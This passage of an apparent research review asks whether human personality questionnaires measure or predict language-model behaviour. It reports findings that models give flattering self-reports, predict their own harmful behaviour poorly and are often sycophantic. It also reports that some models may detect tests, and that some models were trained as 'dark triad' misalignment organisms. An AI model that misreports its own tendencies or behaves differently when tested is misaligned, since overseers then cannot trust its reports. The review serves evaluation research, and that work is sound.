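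Contreras provides the best evidence that models differ in an organised way. The answers of 25 models to items about chatbot habits formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The same factors appeared in both halves of the data, and at least 90% of the items stayed on their original factor when any one developer's models were left out. None of the five correlated significantly with a BFI trait, although with 25 models only a strong correlation could have reached significance. The factors fit poorly in confirmatory analysis, at .53 on the index in the table above, about the same as GPT-4's fit to the Big Five. Contreras relies instead on how consistently the factors reappeared. That consistency suggests that models have stable differences in how they describe themselves, and that the Big Five may be the wrong traits for measuring them.

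### The argument from six features

Four months before their large study, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) made a more general case against personality tests for models in *LLMs Aren't Human*. They list six features that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits and conclude that models do not fully meet any of them, though their verdicts vary from feature to feature.

| Feature | Verdict on models |
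|---|---|
| Traits are internal factors behind the answers | mixed evidence |
| They are stable over time | inconclusive |
| They are consistent across situations | mostly against |
| They capture differences between individuals | limited support |
| They influence behaviour | mixed evidence |
| They are useful summaries of behaviour | against |

The clearest evidence is against models' consistency across situations. Small changes in wording or option order can change a model's answers, as the previous section described. The paper also argues that models lack consistency because they adopt whatever personality a prompt assigns. This is weaker evidence, because an outgoing person can also play a shy character on request.

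Models also fail the individual differences criterion on current evidence, at least for the Big Five, and the 3% figure from July strengthens that conclusion. The paper cites Bodroža and colleagues' finding of limited stability over time, but their results varied so much by model that some models may be stable enough to meet that criterion.

Whether models have internal factors depends partly on how traits are defined. The paper describes them as "deeply grounded in an individual's cognitive and affective processes". If that requires real emotions, no pattern of answers could meet the definition, and the question becomes whether models have emotions. If it requires only a lasting internal cause of consistent answers, experiments can test for one, and their results so far conflict.

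The sixth verdict also depends partly on definition. The paper argues that words people developed to describe one another are very unlikely to suit machines, and points to items about parties and belongings. But the July study found that adapted items could be suitable, so researchers can fix the wording. The traits merged even with the inventory that had done best on content, so rewording items can't fix that problem.

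"Fully met" is also a demanding standard, since human traits are not perfectly consistent either, as Mischel argued in 1968. The six features still support the paper's main conclusion, that these tests do not measure the equivalent of human personality in models, because a clear failure on one essential feature is enough. They don't rule out that models have stable characteristics of their own. Zierahn and colleagues suggest several candidates, including how strictly a model follows instructions and how readily it adapts to the user.

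### The same tests on the MBTI

No published study appears to have tested the factor structure or measurement invariance of models' MBTI answers. Zhang and colleagues called their Form M results faithful because, on each scale, the middle half of a model's scores mostly stayed on one side of 50%, but a steady bias could also produce that pattern. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer in *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits*. They gave people and models both a Big Five inventory and the MBTI, in original and reworded versions, and found that the models' scores varied more than people's between sittings and between wordings. But agreement or disagreement between two versions of a scale doesn't show how many traits the items measure.

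The gap may exist partly because researchers tend to use the MBTI to sort models into sixteen types, as *When Personality Meets Quantization* does. Factor analysis can't be done with the type labels alone. It requires many models' answers to every item and a method suited to two-option answers.

The absence of a failed test is not evidence for the MBTI. Four of the five traits overlap with its scales in people, so whatever makes those traits hard to separate in models could affect the MBTI scales too. On a substitute such as 16Personalities, whose items resemble Big Five items, a model that always gave the sociable, curious, kind and organised answer would come out as ENFJ, the most common result for chat models. The official MBTI might be less prone to this because it asks respondents to choose between two options designed to be equally acceptable. Finding out would require giving it to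 many models and checking whether the four scales stay separate.

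## Do the scores predict what a model does?

Big Five scores have so far predicted little of what language models do. In the most direct tests, they were almost unrelated to how much risk a model took, how honest it was or how readily it gave in to a user. Questions about the specific behaviour predicted it better, but in most models only while the answers were still part of the same conversation. All of this evidence comes from the Big Five or from questions written for models, except for the doubtful link between MBTI types and safety scores.

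### Four tasks borrowed from psychology

*The Personality Illusion* gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, and tested their behaviour on four tasks:

- Risk-taking: the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- Implicit bias: it matched words linked to social groups, such as typically Black and White names, with words such as "good" and "bad".
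- Honesty: it answered factual questions, some of them about invented things, and rated its confidence twice. An honest model's confidence should match its accuracy and stay the same on review.
- Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear: it judged a moral dilemma, then judged it again after a user had disagreed.

For most pairs of trait and task, the expected direction of the relationship came from research on people. Agreeable people, for example, tend to conform more, and extraverted people tend to take more risks.

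About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% had the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An evaluator therefore could not use a model's high agreeableness score to predict whether it would be more or less sycophantic.

Some large models came closer to the human pattern. The share of links in the expected direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance, and luck alone would produce at least one such result among 12 models about a quarter of the time.

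The researchers also told the models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves so much more agreeable that the scores alone could identify the runs with this persona, but their sycophancy changed little or not at all. A persona with strong self-regulation changed the models' questionnaire answers but not how they played the card game. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, personas did alter social media posts, so a persona may change how a model writes without changing what it chooses. If a developer tells a model to be careful and its conscientiousness score rises, the developer still has no evidence that the model takes fewer risks.

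### Asking about the behaviour itself

The questionnaire might explain these results. Big Five items leave out the situation on purpose, so "is helpful and unselfish with others" mentions neither moral dilemmas nor users who disagree. To explore this possibility, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the BFI with questions based on psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior (1991), using eleven models and versions of the same four tasks.

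According to the theory, people's behaviour depends largely on their intentions. Their intentions depend on their attitude (whether they think the behaviour is a good idea), the subjective norm (whether they feel that others expect it) and perceived behavioural control (whether they believe they can do it). The questionnaire items specify an action, its target, the context and the time. For the card game, one item states an intention to "flip cards carefully".

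The team wrote questions about two contrasting policies for each task. For sycophancy, the policies were judging independently and deferring when uncertain. A model rated its attitude and intention towards one policy, then did the task in the same conversation, without being told to act on its answers. Each model did this 54 times per task, covering both policies under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The team scored how well the behaviour fitted the policy and correlated that score with the ratings.

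On risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the three tasks that the theory treats as voluntary, the average correlation was 0.40, within the range that researchers find between people's intentions and their behaviour. The best Big Five trait on any of these tasks reached only about 0.07. Across all four tasks, the team calculated 88 Big Five correlations, one for each combination of model, task and trait. Three were significant, fewer than the four or five expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

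The 0.40 should be interpreted with care, because including opposite policies can be enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose a model always rates independent judgment at 7 and deferring at 3, and never changes an answer under pressure. Its behaviour fits the independent policy perfectly and the deferring policy not at all, so its ratings and behaviour correlate at 1. The ratings match the model's general leaning, but they can't predict how one run will differ from another. Kocielnik and colleagues' plots show two separate clusters of this kind for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias.

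One check compared how much a model's intention differed between the two policies with how much its behaviour differed, under each combination of settings. The correlation was 0.46 for risk-taking but −0.02 for sycophancy. The check doesn't work for honesty, because its two policies are not opposites. So only the card game provides good evidence that stated intentions tracked changes in behaviour.

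The correlation for implicit bias was −0.59. The more strongly models said they intended to avoid bias, the less their behaviour fitted that policy, so a model's stated intention to be unbiased is no evidence that it is. Most models produced strong stereotypes whichever policy the questions described, but they endorsed the unbiased policy more strongly. Their behaviour was therefore a worse fit for the policy they endorsed more. This is a simpler explanation than that of Kocielnik and colleagues, who compare the models to people whose efforts to suppress a bias make it worse.

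The averages also hide large differences between models. Over all four tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic made both. A link found in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model's self-reports predict its behavior.

### The same questions in a separate conversation

If a model has just written that it intends to judge independently, holding firm is a natural continuation of the text. A correlation between scores and behavior within one conversation may therefore show only that the model stays consistent with earlier text, and in normal use that text doesn't include a questionnaire.

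Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations under matching settings. In the table, the specific items measure intention, except for honesty, where they measure attitude. The last column shows the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements.

| Task | Best Big Five trait, same conversation | Specific items, same conversation | Specific items, separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
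|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | .06 | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Sycophancy | .06 | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Honesty | .07 | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Implicit bias | −.03 | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The link between scores and behavior disappeared for sycophancy and mostly remained for honesty. But three models with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 accounted for most of the honesty result, while seven others had correlations of 0.15 or below.

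Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between test scores and behavior. Qwen3 235B, which had come closest to the human pattern in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The models' questionnaire answers stayed fairly similar between conversations, so unstable answers can't explain the collapse for sycophancy. The models' behaviour did change, however. They gave in to the user about 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation, 43% of the time after questions about deferring, and almost never after questions about independent judgment.

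Even the BFI had this effect, although it has no items about giving in to users. Models that had just answered it gave in about 17% of the time. They also turned over 13.2 cards on average, compared with 8.9 without it. An auditor who ran the BFI and a sycophancy test in one conversation would therefore record less than a third of the usual sycophancy rate. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that such an audit could give false assurance, and recommend separate conversations for any test meant to predict behaviour in use.

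Each model was also given 30 different characters to play, such as a retired Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. This made questionnaire answers more repeatable, but it did not restore the link between answers and behaviour in any model that had lost it. A company that gives its chatbot a cautious character could therefore get stable, cautious questionnaire answers while the chatbot behaves much as before.

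### How much of the failure comes from the Big Five?

Mischel argued that broad traits only weakly predict a person's single acts, and this matters for models too. In the research that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, a Big Five trait rarely correlates above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while intentions correlate at about 0.47. A trait therefore usually explains at most about 4% of the variance in a behaviour, while intentions explain about 22%. Even if a Big Five score predicted a model's sycophancy as well as traits usually predict human behaviour, it would be nearly useless for a safety decision.

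The correlations for models are even lower than those for humans, but not always clearly so. Agreeableness correlated with sycophancy at 0.06 in the same conversation, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.21) includes the human figure.

Noise made a link even harder to find in separate conversations. An observed correlation is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour).

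Kocielnik and colleagues gave a model the BFI twice under each setting. The small differences in agreeableness between settings correlated at only 0.07 across the two rounds. With reliability that low, a true correlation of 0.20 between agreeableness and behaviour would appear as 0.20 × √0.07, or about 0.05, even if behaviour were measured with perfect reliability. *The Personality Illusion* relied on similar differences between runs of one model, so it probably had the same problem.

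Personas reduced this noise for openness, whose scores then correlated at 0.61 between conversations. Openness also correlated with risk-taking at 0.21 within one conversation, about the level found in people. But the traits that best predicted sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias had correlations with them of only −0.08 to 0.09, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could still help with choosing between models, where differences between runs matter less, but their evidence is weak. Across the eleven models, only two of eight Big Five comparisons were significant. Models that scored higher on neuroticism took fewer risks, as the researchers expected, but models that scored higher on openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what they expected.

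Specific questions predicted behaviour much better than the BFI under the same conditions, so the choice of framework explains part of the failure. The collapse in separate conversations is due to the models themselves. People usually remember a stated intention when the time comes to act, but a model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answers. Those answers can predict its behaviour only if the same lasting tendency produced both.

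### Tasks that track the traits in people

The tasks could also be at fault if they have little to do with the Big Five. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out by keeping only tasks that correlated with a trait in people. They wrote short scenarios for individual facets of the BFI-2, such as trust and anxiety, and gave them to up to 94 Chinese-speaking participants. Over three rounds, they revised any scenario that didn't correlate with its facet.

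The eleven remaining tasks correlated with their facets at 0.21 to 0.54. These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the team kept the tasks that had worked on a similar kind of sample.

In each task, the respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as a share of points, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 turned each response into a trait score from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed closely with those of human raters. For each of 14 models, the researchers then measured the gap between self-report and decisions:

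gap = average over the five traits of (self-report score − decision score)².

The human gap was 0.445, and 11 of the 14 models had a larger one. The models' self-descriptions were mostly more flattering than their decisions. All 14 described themselves as more conscientious than their decisions suggested, and all but the smallest described themselves as less neurotic. GLM-5 rated its neuroticism at 1.08, almost the minimum, but its decisions scored 3.39. Openness was an exception, as nine models' decisions were more open than their self-descriptions.

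A small gap is not necessarily a good sign. Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest, at 0.189, because both its answers and its decisions stayed near the middle of the scale. The measure may also be unstable, since DeepSeek-V3.1 had a gap of 0.749 in the main results but started at 1.856 in a later experiment on reducing the gap.

Even large gaps between self-reports and decisions would matter little if every model's self-report were too favourable by the same amount, because the scores would still rank the models correctly. Yang and colleagues don't report how well the scores rank the models, but this can be checked from their published averages. Across the 14 models, self-reports and decisions correlate at about 0.45 for conscientiousness, 0.08 for openness, −0.10 for agreeableness, −0.17 for extraversion and −0.42 for neuroticism. With so few models, none of these correlations is statistically significant.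 Still, choosing models for low self-reported neuroticism would, if anything, have favoured those that made more neurotic decisions.

ActTraitBench gives a more positive picture of personas. Yang and colleagues told the models to have a trait level of either 4 or 2, then measured how far their scores were from those targets. If a persona had no effect on decisions, a model would score the same under both targets, and its average miss would be at least 1 point because the targets are 2 points apart. The average miss for decisions was below 1 in every model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.54, compared with 0.31 for its questionnaire answers. Personas changed decisions as well as answers, but the answers came closer to the target in 12 of the 14 models, so an auditor who checked only the questionnaire would usually overestimate how well the persona had worked.

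The team then had models name their traits, say which ones the situation involved and plan a consistent response before deciding. This reduced the average gap by 21%. Like the same-conversation results, this shows that a model acts more consistently with a self-description when the description is in its context.

### Real work and written replies

Psychological tasks are artificial, so a trait might appear only in ordinary work. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for traits in public records of models working as agents, which carry out tasks such as programming by using tools over many steps. They analysed 27,803 runs by 80 models, labelling each action and counting types of words. After adjusting for the task and the surrounding software, they kept 79 features that were stable for each model, recurred across tasks and differed between models.

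These features formed six factors, and the researchers matched four of them with a Big Five trait. For example, planful models state what they will do next at almost every step, which resembles conscientiousness. Conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.12 with this planful style, and extraversion scores at 0.07 with an "energetic" style. Agreeableness scores correlated at −0.20 with a cooperative style, although the match predicts a positive correlation.

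Zhao and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.11, ignoring sign, between the factors and the five traits. Judging from their significance levels, about 65 models had questionnaire scores. Unrelated variables would average about 0.10 in a sample that size, so the questionnaire did no better than chance overall. Single traits could still have a modest link to the factors, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between planfulness and conscientiousness runs from about −0.13 to 0.35.

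The behaviors also correspond only loosely to the traits. An "energetic" model is one that writes phrases such as "let me check", which has little to do with sociability. But questions about the tasks themselves have had limited success too. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behave on 23 aspects of everyday agent tasks, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's requirements. The models' answers only partly matched their behavior.

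Scores on Contreras's chatbot questionnaire had almost no correlation with people's ratings of the models' replies, which supports the same conclusion. To collect the replies, he gave the 25 models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, producing 2,500 replies. A panel of three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

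| Habit | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |

People and AI judges agreed moderately well about most habits, so the replies contained real differences that the self-reports missed. Four of the five correlations between self-reports and people's ratings were still between −0.18 and 0.26 after correction for unreliable ratings, so unreliability doesn't explain why they were weak.

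Guardedness, meaning caution and a readiness to refuse, is the habit that matters most for safety and the one people rated most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-rated verbosity also hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (correlation 0.12). Contreras wrote the items for chatbots, so replacing the Big Five with more suitable traits is evidently not enough to make self-reports predict behavior.

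Validating a questionnaire with AI judges alone can mislead. In the responsiveness row, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so a researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that the scale worked. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and responsiveness was the only habit on which self-reports clearly tracked the AI judges' ratings.

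### Asking a model about its own failures

Researchers can bypass personality traits by asking a model directly how often it would do something harmful. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves* with twelve models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. Their nine evaluations covered sycophancy, lying under pressure, cheating on tests and other behaviour. Each measured how often a model showed the behaviour under various conditions. The sycophancy evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, with academic subjects as the conditions.

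Blandfort and Pawar then compared several ways of predicting which conditions would have higher rates:

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description | .04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | .28 |
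| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | .35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | .53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it slightly better. This suggests that models answer from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Models do behave differently from one another, especially in whether they follow company policies when working as agents, so each had something specific to know about itself. Frontier models did not predict their own behavior significantly better than smaller models did, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

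Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. They gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

These were public evaluations, and some frontier models almost never misbehaved in them, possibly because they detected that they were being tested. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's statement that it would not do something harmful should not reassure anyone. Where nobody can measure the behaviour directly, they recommend using measurements from a similar model or asking the model about AI agents in general, which is as informative as asking about itself and produces answers that flatter it less.

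## Do other frameworks and formats work better?

Replacing the Big Five with another set of traits has not solved its main problems in language models, because the other questionnaires also rely on models' descriptions of themselves. Changing the answer format has helped more. Some newer formats reduce refusals or make answers depend less on the order of the options, but there is still little evidence that any of them predicts what a model does in ordinary use.

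The traits a test measures and the format it uses are separate choices. A researcher can measure either extraversion or honesty by having a model rate statements, rank them or give advice in an imagined situation. If a test with new traits and a new format works better than the Big Five Inventory, either change could be the reason.

### Traits the Big Five leaves out

For safety, the most obvious gap in the Big Five is honesty, which the six-trait HEXACO model includes as honesty–humility. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) uses HEXACO instead of the Big Five because this trait bears directly on ethics and deception, and *Measure what Matters* (2025) cites research linking high scores on it to ethical decisions in people.

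However, the items are a poor fit for chatbots. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) lists honesty–humility items from the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. The four fairness items are about stealing a million dollars, buying stolen property, taking a bribe and using counterfeit money. The four greed items mention wealth, an expensive neighbourhood, an expensive car and luxury goods. A model that truthfully denies wanting to steal a million dollars can still invent a citation. Eight of the twelve items on sincerity, fairness and greed are also reverse-keyed, so a model that tends to choose high ratings would score as less honest than it is.

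HEXACO has the same structural problems as the Big Five. Peereboom and colleagues did not find its six traits in GPT models. HEXACO scores also closely followed the main component that Plisiecki and colleagues linked to socially desirable answering.

The Short Dark Triad covers harmful tendencies more directly, with 27 items on Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy).

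These traits are hard to tell apart in models. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) trained models to show particular dark traits. Machiavellian training raised the average Machiavellianism score from 2.73 to 4.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it raised the psychopathy score even more, from 2.16 to 3.86. That was higher than the 3.58 scored by models trained for psychopathy. The questionnaire could be used to tell that training had made the models darker, but not which trait it had targeted.

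The scores also change when the prompt varies only the Big Five traits. When Fitz and colleagues told Llama-3-70B to be highly extraverted, its narcissism score rose from 3.33 to the maximum of 5.00. Telling it to be low in openness raised its Machiavellianism score from 2.78 to 4.56, which is harder to explain, since a lack of curiosity has little to do with scheming. Agreeableness fell from 4.15 to 2.60 under the same prompt, so the model may have given less desirable answers in general.

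A low score for dark personality traits is weak evidence that a model lacks them, because the undesirable answer is usually easy to recognise. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) examines this by having seven models make themselves look good or bad in a job application or a legal evaluation.

### Sixteen traits and eleven questionnaires

Raymond Cattell's 16PF questionnaire offers more detail than the Big Five, with sixteen scales for narrower traits such as warmth, liveliness and vigilance. It is unrelated to the 16Personalities website. In November 2026, Fedorinina and colleagues published results for 22 models on the 16PF, the BFI-2 and nine other questionnaires, all in Russian.

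On the 16PF, scored from 0 to 100, the models averaged highest on self-sufficiency (72.8) and sensitivity (72.1) and lowest on vigilance (34.7) and warmth (39.3). Four GPT-5 models had nearly identical profiles, so having more scales did little to distinguish them.

The team repeated each questionnaire three times at each of several temperature settings and measured how much the scores varied:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean × 100%.

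Scores on the BFI-2 and the 16PF were very stable, while scores on the depression and anxiety questionnaires varied most. Fedorinina and colleagues point out that people's symptoms also change more than their traits. But a model doesn't go through good and bad weeks between runs as people do, and the measure of variation exaggerates differences in low scores. A standard deviation of 2 points is 2.5% of an average of 80 but 50% of an average of 4. The team acknowledges this effect but believes it does not explain all of the difference.

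Stability depends on the questionnaire as well as the trait. BFI-2 and 16PF scores stayed stable when the temperature changed, but extraversion and neuroticism, which the BFI-2 also measures, were among the more variable scores on the Eysenck Personality Inventory. The team used only one prompt wording, so the results don't show whether the BFI-2 and 16PF scores would stay stable with a different prompt.

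Some of the scores also seem to conflict. The models scored low on the 16PF's vigilance scale, which measures distrust, but most scored high for suspiciousness on a hostility questionnaire. This conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a vigilance score of 34.7 out of 100 is not necessarily low by human standards. Nearly all the models scored high for neuroticism on the Eysenck inventory, while most Big Five studies find low neuroticism. The Russian wording may explain part of that difference.

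The Eysenck inventory also has a Lie Scale, which is meant to detect people who deny small faults that nearly everyone has. Eighteen of the 22 models had elevated scores, which Fedorinina and colleagues attribute to training for safe and sociable answers. The scale is harder to interpret for a chatbot than for a person, because a chatbot that claims never to gossip may be telling the truth.

### The MMPI's checks on its own answers

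The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a clinical test whose second edition, the MMPI-2, has 567 true-or-false statements. Its most useful feature for evaluating models is a set of validity scales, which check whether the answers are worth interpreting. One of them, True Response Inconsistency, detects respondents who answer "true" (or "false") to both statements in pairs with opposite content. Another, Variable Response Inconsistency, detects careless or random answering by counting contradictions between answers that should match.

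*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva et al., 2025) tried the test on models playing assigned roles. Each prompt described a person, quoted a statement from the test and left the model to complete the person's answer. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time, which triggered the first check, so the team excluded it. Among the other models, most scales had a Cronbach's alpha of around 0.8. Alphas began to fall when the score for contradictions passed 60, and results became untrustworthy above 80, the usual cutoff for people, so models may need a stricter cutoff.

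These checks would have caught the worst cases in Meyer and colleagues' study, the five models that gave the same number for every item. They can't catch a model that gives consistent but flattering answers. The MMPI has separate scales for defensive answering, but they have the same problem as the Eysenck Lie Scale.

The evidence for the MMPI's other scales is weaker. Large instruction-tuned models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time when a role included a symptom or its opposite, but the prompts closely resembled what the scales measure. The obsessiveness prompt, for instance, mentioned compulsive counting and intrusive thoughts.

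Vasiliuk and colleagues also standardised the scores on 41 models instead of on people:

T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − average for models) / standard deviation for models.

A depression score of 50 is therefore average for a language model in these roles, and doesn't show how the model compares with a person.

Some scores did correlate with behaviour. Models with higher Defensiveness scores gave longer answers to two sets of test questions, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.81. Models with higher depression scores changed their answers more often as the prompt went from polite to rude, but only on one of the two sets. Judging from the significance levels, these correlations come from about eleven models. Defensiveness may not explain the longer answers, because training a model as an assistant could raise both its score and the length of its answers.

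### Ranking statements instead of rating them

A model that favours high numbers can inflate a rating but not a ranking. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, used this to build a forced-choice version of the 120-item IPIP-NEO:

1. Six models rated how socially desirable each statement was, from 1 to 10, and the team took the median.
2. The team grouped the statements into blocks of three. Each block covered three different traits, and its statements differed by no more than two points in desirability.
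3. Each model ranked the three statements by how well they described it. The top one earned its trait +1 and the bottom one −1, with the signs switched for reverse-keyed items.
4. The team presented every block in all six possible orders and repeated the test with five different groupings.

The official MBTI also uses forced choice, but its two options represent opposite ends of one scale. In this format, the options represent different traits and are matched for desirability, which is meant to leave the model without an obviously flattering choice.

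The table shows how consistent the six models were in each format. For rankings, it gives the average share of the six presentations in which a model put two statements in its more common order. For ratings on a 7-point scale, it gives the average gap between a trait's forward-keyed and reverse-keyed scores, calculated from Li and colleagues' consistency index.

| Model | Agreement between rankings | Gap in ratings (points, maximum 6) |
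|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 78% | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 2.1 |

Li and colleagues put both results on a scale that ends at 1 and conclude that most models are more consistent when ranking than when rating. But the two columns measure different faults, so the numbers can't be compared directly. Random rankings would score about 66%, because one order of any two statements usually appears more often than the other by chance. Part of the gap in ratings may also reflect real differences between facets, since some facets have only forward-keyed items and others only reverse-keyed ones. Even so, Llama's gap of 4.7 points is large enough to make its ratings close to useless, while its rankings were clearly better than chance.

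Ranking also changed the profiles. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly equal when models rated statements, but conscientiousness was clearly higher in most models when they ranked them. Extraversion was much lower in the rankings. Forced choice may therefore help separate traits that get similar scores when a model rates every desirable statement highly.

The disadvantage is that rankings give little information about how strong a trait is overall. In a block of three forward-keyed statements, the scores are always +1, 0 and −1, so a model that fits all three statements perfectly can produce the same ranking as a model that fits none of them. Mixing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in a block loosens this restriction but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues say that forced choice better captures differences between models, but in one of their own examples, GPT-3.5 stood out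 from the other models when it rated statements and resembled them when it ranked them.

### Scenarios and open answers

A test can also present situations instead of asking for self-descriptions. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this kind, called TRAIT, in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* They started from the 71 items of the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad and had GPT-4 expand them into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour. GPT-4 then combined each description with five everyday situations from a database of common-sense knowledge, which gave 8,000 questions. Each question has four options, two showing a high level of the trait and two a low level. The score is the percentage of high choices, averaged over two arrangements of the options.

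In one extraversion question, someone who walks to clear their mind says that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful and asks what to do. Advice to walk alone counts as low extraversion, and advice to keep the walks sociable counts as high. Two psychology professionals checked 200 answer options and identified the intended level 97.5% of the time.

The scenarios nearly eliminated refusals. When eight models could reply freely, they refused 53.9% of the original BFI items but only 3.1% of TRAIT's Big Five questions. Reversing the options changed 62.0% of BFI answers and 33.5% of TRAIT answers, though some of that improvement may come from TRAIT having four options instead of five. Rewording the questions changed about a quarter of the answers on both tests.

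TRAIT's scores are hard to interpret, however. The person in the example wants peace, so recommending a solo walk may show attention to the user's needs rather than introversion. The extraversion scores of 35 for GPT-4 and 27 for Claude Sonnet may therefore partly reflect sensible advice. Answers also depended heavily on the situation. For agreeableness, models split their choices three to two across the five versions of a description 51.9% of the time, compared with the 62.5% expected from tossing a fair coin for each version.

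High scores on the dark traits can be misleading too. Two small base models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B, scored 48 and 46 for psychopathy, while GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet scored 0. Answering at random would give a score of 50, so the small models may have been guessing.

TRAIT helps show which stage of training makes a model's answers agreeable. Training a Llama 2 model on example instructions and replies raised its agreeableness score by 22.9 points. Further training on preferred answers added only 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues found that the preference data contained roughly equal amounts of agreeable and disagreeable text, so other preference data might have a larger effect.

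The new format did not separate overlapping traits. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be highly psychopathic, it scored 99 for psychopathy, 92 for Machiavellianism and 89 for narcissism. Telling it only to be disagreeable raised all three scores to about 80.

*LMLPA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rating scale with open answers. They rewrote the 44 BFI items as questions about a model's use of language and revised them with five psychology experts. For example, an item about being depressed became a question about how much the model writes text expressing "sadness, hopelessness, or low energy". The model answers in a sentence that includes a word such as "often" or "never", and another model converts the sentence into a score from 1 to 5.

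A model's explanation sometimes clarifies a misleading one-word answer. When asked to what extent it writes disrespectful text, GPT-4 Turbo answered "never" in one run and "always" in another, but in the second run it explained that it always tries to be respectful.

Zheng and colleagues reversed the order of the options and measured agreement with weighted kappa, which was 0.877 for their open-question system and 0.401 for the ordinary BFI. But the 0.877 comes from reversing the scale that the rating model used, not the words offered to the model taking the test. Reversing those words gave a kappa of 0.730, which is a fairer comparison. The confidence intervals for 0.730 and 0.401 overlap slightly, though the open questions probably still do better. The results also depend on which model does the rating. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated with those of three human raters at 0.83 to 0.88, but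 Llama 3 gave very different scores when the rating scale was reversed (kappa 0.279).

The analysis did not recover the five traits from open answers either. With 250 persona prompts, it found four components, and many conscientiousness items grouped with openness or neuroticism. Open answers are also still self-descriptions.

### Measuring activations instead of answers

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. In January 2026, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used activations to estimate Big Five traits. They prompted a model to show a trait strongly, to show its opposite and to answer neutrally, and averaged the activations for each condition. Then they calculated how far the neutral average lies along the line from "low" to "high":

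position = (neutral − low) · (high − low) / |high − low|².

The dot multiplies matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. A position of 0 means that neutral answers look like the low condition inside the model, and 1 means that they look like the high condition. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges how strongly the written answers in the low and high conditions express the trait, from 0 to 100. The final score is

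low score + position × (high score − low score).

If the judge gives 10 to the low answers and 90 to the high ones, and the position is 0.4, the model scores 42.

The team compared four methods by repeating each with ten sets of differently worded prompts. The table gives the averages and standard deviations for two examples.

| Method | Extraversion, Qwen-2.5-7B | Neuroticism, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
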